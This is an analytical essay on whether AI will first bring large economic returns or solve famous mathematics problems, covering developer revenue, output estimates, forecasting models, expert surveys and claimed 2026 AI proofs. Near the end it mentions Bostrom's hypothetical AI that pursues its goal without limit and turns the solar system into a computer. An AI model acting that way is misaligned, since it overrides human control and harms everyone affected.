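Anthropic has committed to spending about 13 years' worth of revenue at its third-quarter pace, and OpenAI about 19. The payments are spread over several years, but Anthropic must pay $70 billion within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the same pace. Both companies are betting that sales will keep growing quickly, so present revenue can't show whether selling AI will be profitable in the long run.

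### A definition of general AI based on profit

An agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used profit to decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that work largely by themselves and do most economically valuable work better than people. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to support its work on AGI. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under a later agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the most that its earliest investors were entitled to receive.

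The definition mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on it. A profit figure is easier to check than the charter's definition, but it is a poor test of ability. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, but that profit did not show that it had built general AI. OpenAI could make as much from an assistant that people supervise all day. A company might also earn little from a system that could do every job if competitors sold equally good ones.

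OpenAI has not come close to making $100 billion. But the reported wording is about what its systems could earn, so the company might have argued from a forecast rather than actual earnings.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025. A panel of independent experts must now verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Microsoft also gained rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any developed after AGI, so it has less to lose from a declaration. The panel can consider ability directly instead of relying on a profit figure. But its verdict will be harder to predict, because the experts must first decide what counts as human-level intelligence.

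### What customers gain

Customers' growing spending is some evidence that they benefit. Anthropic had about 250 customers that each spent at least $10 million over the year to September, and companies seldom spend that much on something they consider useless. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But some customers may be spending to experiment, or because they fear falling behind their competitors. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, and any benefit to them may have come at other people's expense.

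Companies report the results more directly in surveys. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet only 37% of respondents said AI had affected earnings before interest and taxes at all, the same share as the year before.

This is weak evidence about the size of the gains. A company whose earnings rose by 0.1% counts the same as one whose earnings rose by 10%, so the average gain could have grown while the share stayed flat. Managers also have to guess what their company would have earned without AI. Still, if AI had greatly improved results at most large companies, many more than 37% would probably have noticed some effect.

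Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked AI's effect on software from writing code to releasing programs and attracting users. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that they found coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

A simple calculation shows how so much extra coding could lead to so few extra releases. An increase of 180% makes coding 2.8 times as fast. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work on a release and AI speeds up nothing else. The time per release falls to

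0.36/2.8 + 0.64 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so developers can produce about 30% more releases. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could produce only about 56% more, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and fix it. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and there are other possible explanations, such as longer programs or code that nobody needed.

The number of people who want the software also limits downloads. If all developers release 30% more programs but users install no more than before, the average program gets fewer users. Developers may become much more productive, and AI companies may sell a lot of coding help, without the public getting much more software that it wants. The extra programs could still be better or cheaper than the old ones, which download counts would not show.

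### How much national output might rise

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the best-known low estimates in 2024, when he predicted that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation as follows:

- about 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages, are exposed to automation by language models;
- automation would be worth the cost for 23% of these, so AI takes over 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks;
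- AI saves about 30% of the labour cost of those tasks, and labour is about half of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 15%;
- the same money then buys 1/0.85 ≈ 1.176 times as much, a gain of 17.6%.

Multiplying the share of tasks by the gain gives 4.6% × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%. Using the 15% cost saving instead gives 0.69%, which is close to Acemoglu's own figure.

The logic is that a large improvement in a small part of the economy makes only a small difference to the whole. If AI could take over half of all tasks, automation were worthwhile for 80% of those and total costs fell by 30%, the same method would give a gain of about 17%. These numbers are invented, and simple multiplication is less reliable when the changes are large, but they show how much the result depends on the inputs.

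The 23% is a particularly doubtful input because it comes from research on computer vision, where a company might need to build a separate system for each task. A language model can do many tasks with little extra set-up, so automation may be worthwhile more often. Falling prices would raise the share further.

Erdil's main objection is that the calculation counts only tasks that AI could already do. He considers the estimate reasonable for a technology that is just a better version of existing language models, but he expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from tasks it cannot yet perform. As evidence, he reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time. The table doesn't include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, all of which AI could do by 2025. An estimate based on that table would have left out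 most of what AI companies now sell.

Erdil also gives a rough probability of much larger change. He assumes that the computing power needed to discover learning algorithms as good as the brain's is between what developers have already used, 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. He also assumes that each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to be enough. He expects total use to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 to 19 steps and gives a chance of roughly 20%. He halves this for uncertainty about the model, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but thinks the true figure is higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power.

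The assumption that every step is equally likely mostly reflects ignorance of the real odds. However, even a small chance of human-level AI greatly raises the expected gain. If human-level AI would raise output by 50% within Acemoglu's ten-year period, a 10% chance of it would add five percentage points to the expected gain, about seven times his entire estimate. His estimate could therefore be right for the most likely outcome but far too low as an average across possible outcomes.

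### Whether adoption takes decades

Narayanan gives a reason to expect slow economic change even if Erdil is right about AI's abilities. In AI as Normal Technology, he argues that breakthrough technologies take a long time to spread because the things they depend on do not exist yet. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor, and had to rearrange their buildings and working methods to get the full benefit. Narayanan also points out that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, yet many people are only now noticing them.

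Waymo is a weaker example of slow adoption than electricity is. Its cars could not drive safely without a person when testing began, so much of the delay came from improving the technology rather than persuading people to use it. Software also spreads more easily than cars or motors, because customers already have computers and internet connections. Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, which would be hard to explain if companies needed decades just to start using AI.

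Companies may have bought AI quickly but reorganised their work slowly, which would explain both McKinsey's flat 37% and the gap between coding activity and releases. The same results would also be expected if AI still couldn't do enough of each job, so they don't settle whether adoption or ability is the main obstacle.

The answer may change once AI can work alone. A company using a tool that does 40% of a job has to decide who does the rest, who checks the output and what to do with the time saved. An AI that did the whole job could replace an employee with much less reorganisation, and might even plan the reorganisation itself. Laws, customers' distrust and a shortage of computing power would still slow its spread. Narayanan's historical examples are therefore a better guide to the effects of present AI products than to those of an AI that needs no supervision.

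### Which thresholds AI has passed

The table applies the four measures to the position in early December 2026.

| Threshold | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion in one quarter | Developer's revenue | Anthropic passed it in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI reportedly reached it in the third |
| $100 billion in one year | Developer's revenue | Neither company has passed it |
| Operating profit in one quarter | Developer's profit | Anthropic passed it in the second quarter, then made a loss |
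| Operating profit in a full year | Developer's profit | Neither company has passed it |
| $100 billion in profits | Developer's profit | Neither company is close |
| Some effect on earnings at most companies | Customers' gains | Not passed, at 37% in McKinsey's survey |
| A gain of 0.7% from AI | National output | Not established, and Acemoglu's ten years run until 2034 |

If "large economic returns" means a developer's revenue, the milestone was reached by June 2026, more than two months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. It has not yet been reached if the phrase means lasting profit or a clear rise in national output. None of the revenue in the table shows that an AI can earn large sums by itself, as the business test requires.

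## Putting a probability on the order, and how past forecasts fared

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to settle a famous open problem in about five years and to run a business alone in about ten. The open problem looks likely to be settled first, but the two dates don't show how likely. If both dates are very uncertain, that order may be only slightly more likely than the reverse. It may be almost certain, though, if whatever delays one milestone also delays the other.

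### Constant yearly rates

The simplest model gives each milestone a constant rate. A rate of 0.3 a year means that, until the milestone arrives, the chance of its arriving in any short period is 0.3 times the length of that period in years. If milestones A and B have rates a and b and arrive independently, the probability that A comes first is

a/(a + b)

If A arrives at rate a and B at rate b, their chances of arriving in any short period are in the ratio a to b, so A comes first with probability a/(a + b). With a rate of 0.3 for the proof and 0.1 for the business, the proof has a 75% chance of coming first.

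If all AI progress became twice as fast, the rates would be 0.6 and 0.2. The median wait would fall from 2.3 years to 1.2 for the proof and from 6.9 years to 3.5 for the business, but the proof would still come first 75% of the time. An optimist and a sceptic can therefore disagree greatly about dates and still agree on the probability of the order, if they agree on the ratio of the rates.

Faster AI progress can change the order when part of the wait doesn't depend on AI. Suppose a proof takes two years to find and another two to certify, while a business takes five years to earn large returns. The certified proof comes first, after four years. If AI progresses twice as fast, the proof takes one year to find but still two to certify, for a total of three years, and the business comes first, after two and a half.

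The formula can also convert a probability into a ratio of rates. In November 2025, the 230 forecasters on isinlor's Metaculus question gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem. If both rates are constant, that implies they expected people to solve such problems about 1.6 times as fast as AI would.

A deadline can hide how confident someone is about the order. If the proof has a rate of 0.3 a year and the business a rate of 0.1, there is a 41% chance that the proof comes first and arrives within two years, a 14% chance that the business does, and a 45% chance that neither arrives by then. Someone who answers "41%" to a question with a two-year deadline may therefore be 75% confident that the proof will come first.

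### Waiting times with a shared cause

Constant rates are unrealistic for a technology that keeps improving, because they make success no more likely in the tenth year than in the first. A common alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It is defined by its median, m, and its spread, s, the standard deviation of that logarithm. With a median of 5 years and a spread of 0.8, the wait has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 2.2 and 11 years.

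For two such milestones, the probability that A comes first is

Φ( ln(m_B/m_A) ÷ √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two waiting times. If the medians are 5 and 10 years and both spreads are 0.8, the milestone with the earlier median comes first about 73% of the time when the dates are independent (ρ = 0) and about 91% of the time when ρ = 0.8.

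The correlation matters because chips, investment and general training methods affect almost everything AI does, so they move both dates together. If slow progress in these areas makes every milestone take three times as long, the medians become 15 and 30 years and the proof still comes first. Only causes that affect one milestone without the other, such as a new proof-search method or a law against AI traders, can reverse the order. When the correlation is 0.8, such causes account for a fifth of the variance in the logarithm of each milestone's time.

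If two milestones have the same median and spread, each has a 50% chance of coming first, however strongly their dates are correlated. The correlation could also be negative, for example if laboratories funded work on mathematics by cutting work on business agents. A correlation of −0.5 would lower the 73% probability to 69%.

Nobody can measure this correlation directly, because each milestone happens only once. The formula is still useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two forecasters who give 73% and 91% may expect the same dates but assume different correlations.

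### Two ways to estimate the dates

Erdil describes two methods forecasters use to estimate when AI will be able to do a task. One is to extrapolate from what AI can do now and how fast it has been improving. The other is to reason from first principles about how difficult the task is, using facts such as the brain's computing power, the amount of training data and how hard it is to get feedback.

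In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that the rest would take a century or longer. Kurzweil had reasoned from first principles in 1999. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, then used the historical growth in computing power to predict human-level AI in 2029.

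Erdil argues that extrapolators tend to imagine future AI as a better version of present AI. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers were limited by a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. They concluded that computers would do best where success was easy to measure. They were soon wrong about the rules, since nobody writes out the steps a language model follows. Measurable success still turned out to matter, but because it makes reinforcement learning easier. Someone who relied on Frey and Osborne's conclusion might have ranked mathematics early for a reason that was about to become obsolete.

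In the mid-2010s, when most successful AI systems learned to predict labels from examples, some economists began describing them as "prediction machines". That description also became a poor guide once models could write essays and programs.

Erdil thinks extrapolation is often better for judging how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do to some minimal standard. For tasks that AI can't do at all or does very badly, he prefers to reason from first principles, because scores near zero provide no useful trend. A straight line through them might put success centuries away, but benchmark scores have repeatedly risen much faster than a straight line would suggest.

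A forecaster judging whether AI will first produce a proof or run a business may need both methods. In early 2025, models were improving rapidly at competition mathematics, so a forecaster could extrapolate the trend. There was no comparable record of AI running real businesses, so a forecaster had to consider data, feedback and the consequences of mistakes.

Erdil's examples don't show that reasoning from first principles is generally more accurate, because he chose extrapolations that had failed and doesn't compare them with failed first-principles forecasts. Kurzweil's date hasn't arrived yet. Reasoning from first principles can also leave the date very uncertain, as Erdil's own estimate of the computing power needed to find brain-like algorithms does. But a forecaster who only wants the order needs to know which task is harder, not how long either will take.

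### What AI researchers expected

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, respondents expected AI to prove famous theorems very late. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. Respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Each person judged only four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

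The researchers thought AI had at least an even chance of doing 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years. They expected it to handle telephone banking, write a bestselling novel and do a retail salesperson's whole job by roughly the mid-2030s. They expected solving a Millennium Prize problem and proving publishable theorems to come later, along with wiring a house and doing a surgeon's job.

That is roughly the order to expect from people who judged tasks by how hard they are for humans, but events have gone against it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof showed in September 2026 that an AI could solve a Millennium problem with some human direction, while nobody has shown an AI doing everything a retail salesperson does. However, the survey was about what a laboratory could build, and the lack of an AI salesperson doesn't prove that one can't be built. Perhaps no leading laboratory has tried hard to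 build one.

The dates depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave 2116, which is 69 years later, although the two events are almost the same. The answer format also affected the dates. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put the all-tasks milestone 34 years away, compared with 17 years for people who gave years for fixed probabilities.

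When a forecaster compares dates from two different kinds of question, their order may therefore come from the wording. The wording probably doesn't explain why the researchers put the salesperson before the Millennium problem, because the salesperson question was about an occupation, and that wording seems to produce later dates.

The dates also moved over time. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes nearly all the questions as identical to those in 2016 and 2022, so the answers are fairly comparable. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11. But for 15 of the 18 tasks also covered in 2016, researchers in 2023 expected later dates than those surveyed in 2016 had.

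### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the Millennium problems more directly. Between August and September 2025, it surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. In *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

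The experts disagreed more than the medians suggest. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often pointed out that mathematics has a clear structure and that proofs can be checked. Those with low forecasts often thought the problems needed deep new concepts that language models couldn't produce, or an entirely new kind of AI.

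*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports forecasts of commercial use from the same project. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. If that median means a 50% chance of reaching 18% by then, the work milestone was more likely than the Millennium problem, which had a 20% chance by the same year.

These figures narrow the probability of each order but don't determine it. If the two milestones were independent, there would be a 40% chance that only the work milestone had happened by 2030 and a 10% chance that only the Millennium milestone had. If the Millennium milestone never came without the work milestone, those chances would be 30% and zero. In both cases the panel's medians made the work milestone the clear favourite. The work milestone would have come before the Navier–Stokes proof only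 if AI's share of work hours had quadrupled in about a year.

The median expert also expected AI to provide daily companionship for 15% of adults by 2030. Companionship doesn't require passing a Turing test, since people can enjoy talking to something they know is a machine. Metaculus forecasters also ranked a real conversational test ahead of mathematics. In October 2025 they gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet before 2030, far higher than the chance they gave of an AI independently solving a Millennium problem by then.

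### The delay before a result counts

Most of these forecasts could still score well under the panel's rules, even though AI-assisted proofs arrived in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution. Because the institute waits at least two years after publication, he gave a 2% probability for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040.

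The Navier–Stokes proof appeared in September 2026, so the institute cannot recognise it under these rules before September 2028. The correct answer for 2027 should therefore be "no". Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). Lower scores are better. Mayland's 2% would score 0.0004 and the experts' 10%, 0.01. Someone who foresaw the 2026 proofs but overlooked the two-year rule and answered 90% would score 0.81.

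The 2030 question is harder to forecast. A proof published in a journal in 2027 could qualify in 2029, but the institute has recognised only one Millennium problem as solved, the Poincaré conjecture, and that recognition came seven years after publication. A panel of five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". If Masullo can repair his own draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge's could have difficulty meeting the last of these conditions.

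Other forecasts used different pass conditions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The play-money market *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* had "end of 2028" in its title but closed at the end of 2027, and a commenter asked how much human help it allowed. A similar market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, divided the period to 2050 into ranges of years.

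| Forecast | Made | Probability | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 39% before 2030 | Independent AI, journal publication |
| *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* | April 2025 | 24% by the end of 2027 or 2028 | Unclear |
| *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* | July 2025 | 31% by the end of 2029 | A formally accepted proof |
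| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | August–September 2025 | 20% by 2030 | Substantial help from AI, recognition by the Clay institute |
| Metaculus, the same question as in January 2025 | June 2026 | 26.5% before 2030 | Independent AI, journal publication |

The median date in the Metaculus forecast slipped from December 2033 to December 2035 in the 17 months before June 2026, even though OpenAI had announced its solution to the unit distance problem in May. But there were only 14 forecasters at the start and 17 at the end, so one or two people could have caused much of the change.

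None of these probabilities was absurd, because events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. Showing a bias takes many forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term questions from a tournament it held in 2022 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both groups underestimated progress in AI. At least one question suggests that superforecasters were still doing so in late 2026. According to Understanding AI, they gave a 10% chance that an additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the Riemann proof arrived in November.

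Even professional forecasters can mislead readers about what they asked. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error, later corrected, in how the institute reported one of its panel's questions. The error was to confuse predicting an outcome with predicting how other people will judge it.

### Hindsight about the panel's reasons

The panel members wrote down their reasons a year before the proofs appeared, so hindsight did not influence them. Some experts argued that the proofs would come because software can check them, but many others knew that proofs were checkable and still expected the problems to remain unsolved.

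Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast, and suspected that experts with lower forecasts had missed it or put more weight on the prize rules.

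Forecasters who relied on Hassabis's claim got the right problem and missed the date by only about two months. But a different company announced the proof, which used a strategy that two mathematicians had developed largely outside the field's mainstream. The forecasters deserve credit for treating his claim as evidence, though luck may have made the claim look better than it was.

In June 2025, 15 months before OpenAI announced its proof, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute took the opposite view and said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

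### Barnett's forecast

Barnett's forecast in the Epoch AI essay is one of the few precise enough to grade. He gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI working alone, given 30 days per statement, would prove or disprove arbitrary statements more accurately than any mathematician.

The Riemann proof doesn't meet these conditions. Serious work on it began on 6 October and the breakthrough came 40 days later, on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge set the direction throughout, and the proof could have taken much longer without his earlier work on the toy problem.

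OpenAI's agents took only 88 hours to prove their Navier–Stokes result, but people had picked that problem as the most promising of several. An AI that met Barnett's conditions would have to work on whichever statement it received.

Neither proof shows how often AI succeeds, which is what Barnett's forecast is about. To find out, somebody would have to choose a representative set of statements in advance and give both an AI and leading mathematicians 30 days for each. Epoch AI's fixed list of 68 Erdős problems comes with a fixed budget but no human competitors. It also contains only problems that people have failed to solve, whereas "arbitrary" statements would include many that a specialist could settle in an afternoon.

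The word "arbitrary" may help the AI more than it seems. No mathematician is expert in every field, so a leading number theorist would do badly on many statements about fluids or geometry. An AI that was good at every field could have the highest average even if specialists beat it in their own.

The less likely the 2026 proofs would have been if Barnett's forecast were wrong, the more they should raise the 60%. Suppose the chance of seeing such proofs by November 2026 was 50% if his forecast was right and 10% if it was wrong. The odds that he is right then rise fivefold, from 1.5:1 to 7.5:1, and the probability becomes 88%. If the chances were instead 50% and 40%, the probability rises only to 65%. A figure nearer 88% seems more reasonable, because models that can't yet prove ordinary theorems reliably would rarely solve two such famous problems in three months, even with expert guidance.

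Barnett's forecast is therefore unproven but on track, with a year to go. His prediction about the order, that AI workers able to operate a computer reliably would arrive significantly later, is also unproven but on track. In November 2026, none of the leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. However, he didn't give a probability for the order, so nobody can score his confidence in it.

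### Public bets on AI

The mathematician Daniel Litt has lost a public bet against AI. In March 2025 he started a social media thread mocking exaggerated predictions about the technology. The thread led to a bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. By August 2026 Litt had conceded, before AI had solved any Millennium problem.

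His concession carries more weight than a change of opinion would because it meant losing the bet and he was well qualified to judge the mathematics. The bet also avoided the delay that affects the Millennium questions, since the two bettors could settle it as soon as they agreed. But it covered only mathematics, so it gives no direct evidence about when AI would pass the other milestones.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers a wider range of public predictions. By September it had settled five of them. The only one it graded as correct was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It graded four as wrong, including predictions that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would write 90% of code.

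That pattern fits the view that mathematics comes before ordinary work, but five predictions are far too few to establish it. The site also deliberately collects the "loudest" claims, and people who make loud claims about jobs may exaggerate more than those who make them about mathematics contests.

### Two readings of the 2026 proofs

How much the proofs should change forecasts for the other milestones depends on how much those milestones have in common with mathematics. In the log-normal model, suppose the median is 5 years for a proof and 10 for a business, each with a spread of 0.8, and the proof arrives after two years. If the dates are independent, the median for the business stays at about 10 years from the starting point. If their correlation is 0.8, it falls to about five years, or three years after the proof. A strong correlation therefore makes the order more predictable, but the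 second milestone should also follow sooner if the first comes early.

Yudkowsky takes the proofs as a sign of general and dangerous ability. He compared the Riemann result to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, and emphasised that people had named the hypothesis as a warning sign in advance. Naming it in advance rules out hindsight but doesn't show that the sign is reliable. Understanding AI traces some of the hypothesis's symbolic importance to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 imagined an AI that turned the solar system into a computer to prove it. Bostrom's example was about an AI that pursues its goal without limit, and such an AI could be dangerous at almost any task.

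The forecaster Robert de Neufville drew a more modest conclusion from AI's success in mathematics. He had doubted that language models could match skilled human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that their solutions to important open problems removed this doubt. He works with an AI forecasting company, which gives him an interest in the answer, but contest results support him. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest to predict many kinds of events, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

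This counts against the idea that the ability is limited to mathematics and code. The winning systems read the news and reason about politics and business, and they run on ordinary language models not trained specifically for those questions. However, forecasting resembles mathematics in that the answers eventually become known. Developers can give a system only the information available before a past event, see how well it would have predicted the outcome, and change its instructions. They can repeat this as often as they like, whereas a shopkeeper cannot test a new approach on last year's customers.

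The narrow reading is therefore more plausible if the limit depends on how easily developers can check success rather than on the subject. That version explains both the Metaculus Cup results and the proofs. It also fits the failures at Epoch AI's office work and at open-ended AI research, where the agents had to judge for themselves whether their work was good enough.

Good forecasts don't always bring large returns either. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth, used its AI to bet on a prediction market with a $100,000 portfolio, the same sum as in Suleyman's business test. The portfolio gained 6% between June and September. One developer at another forecasting company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was among the best results in the market's history, so luck and selection may explain much of it.

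The narrow reading is better as a description of what present models can do than as a prediction of how long the gap will last. Understanding AI notes that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to some of the mathematical work that improves AI models. If AI can now do much of that work, progress could speed up everywhere, including on tasks that are hard to check. That would shrink the gap between the proof and the business, even though the ability behind the proof was narrow.

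The two readings lead to different expectations for 2027. If the ability is general, models should soon start producing office work that an employer would accept, including kinds that developers have built no special training tasks for. If it depends on the work being easy to check, models should improve mainly on work that developers have found a way to score, and people should still need to correct the rest.
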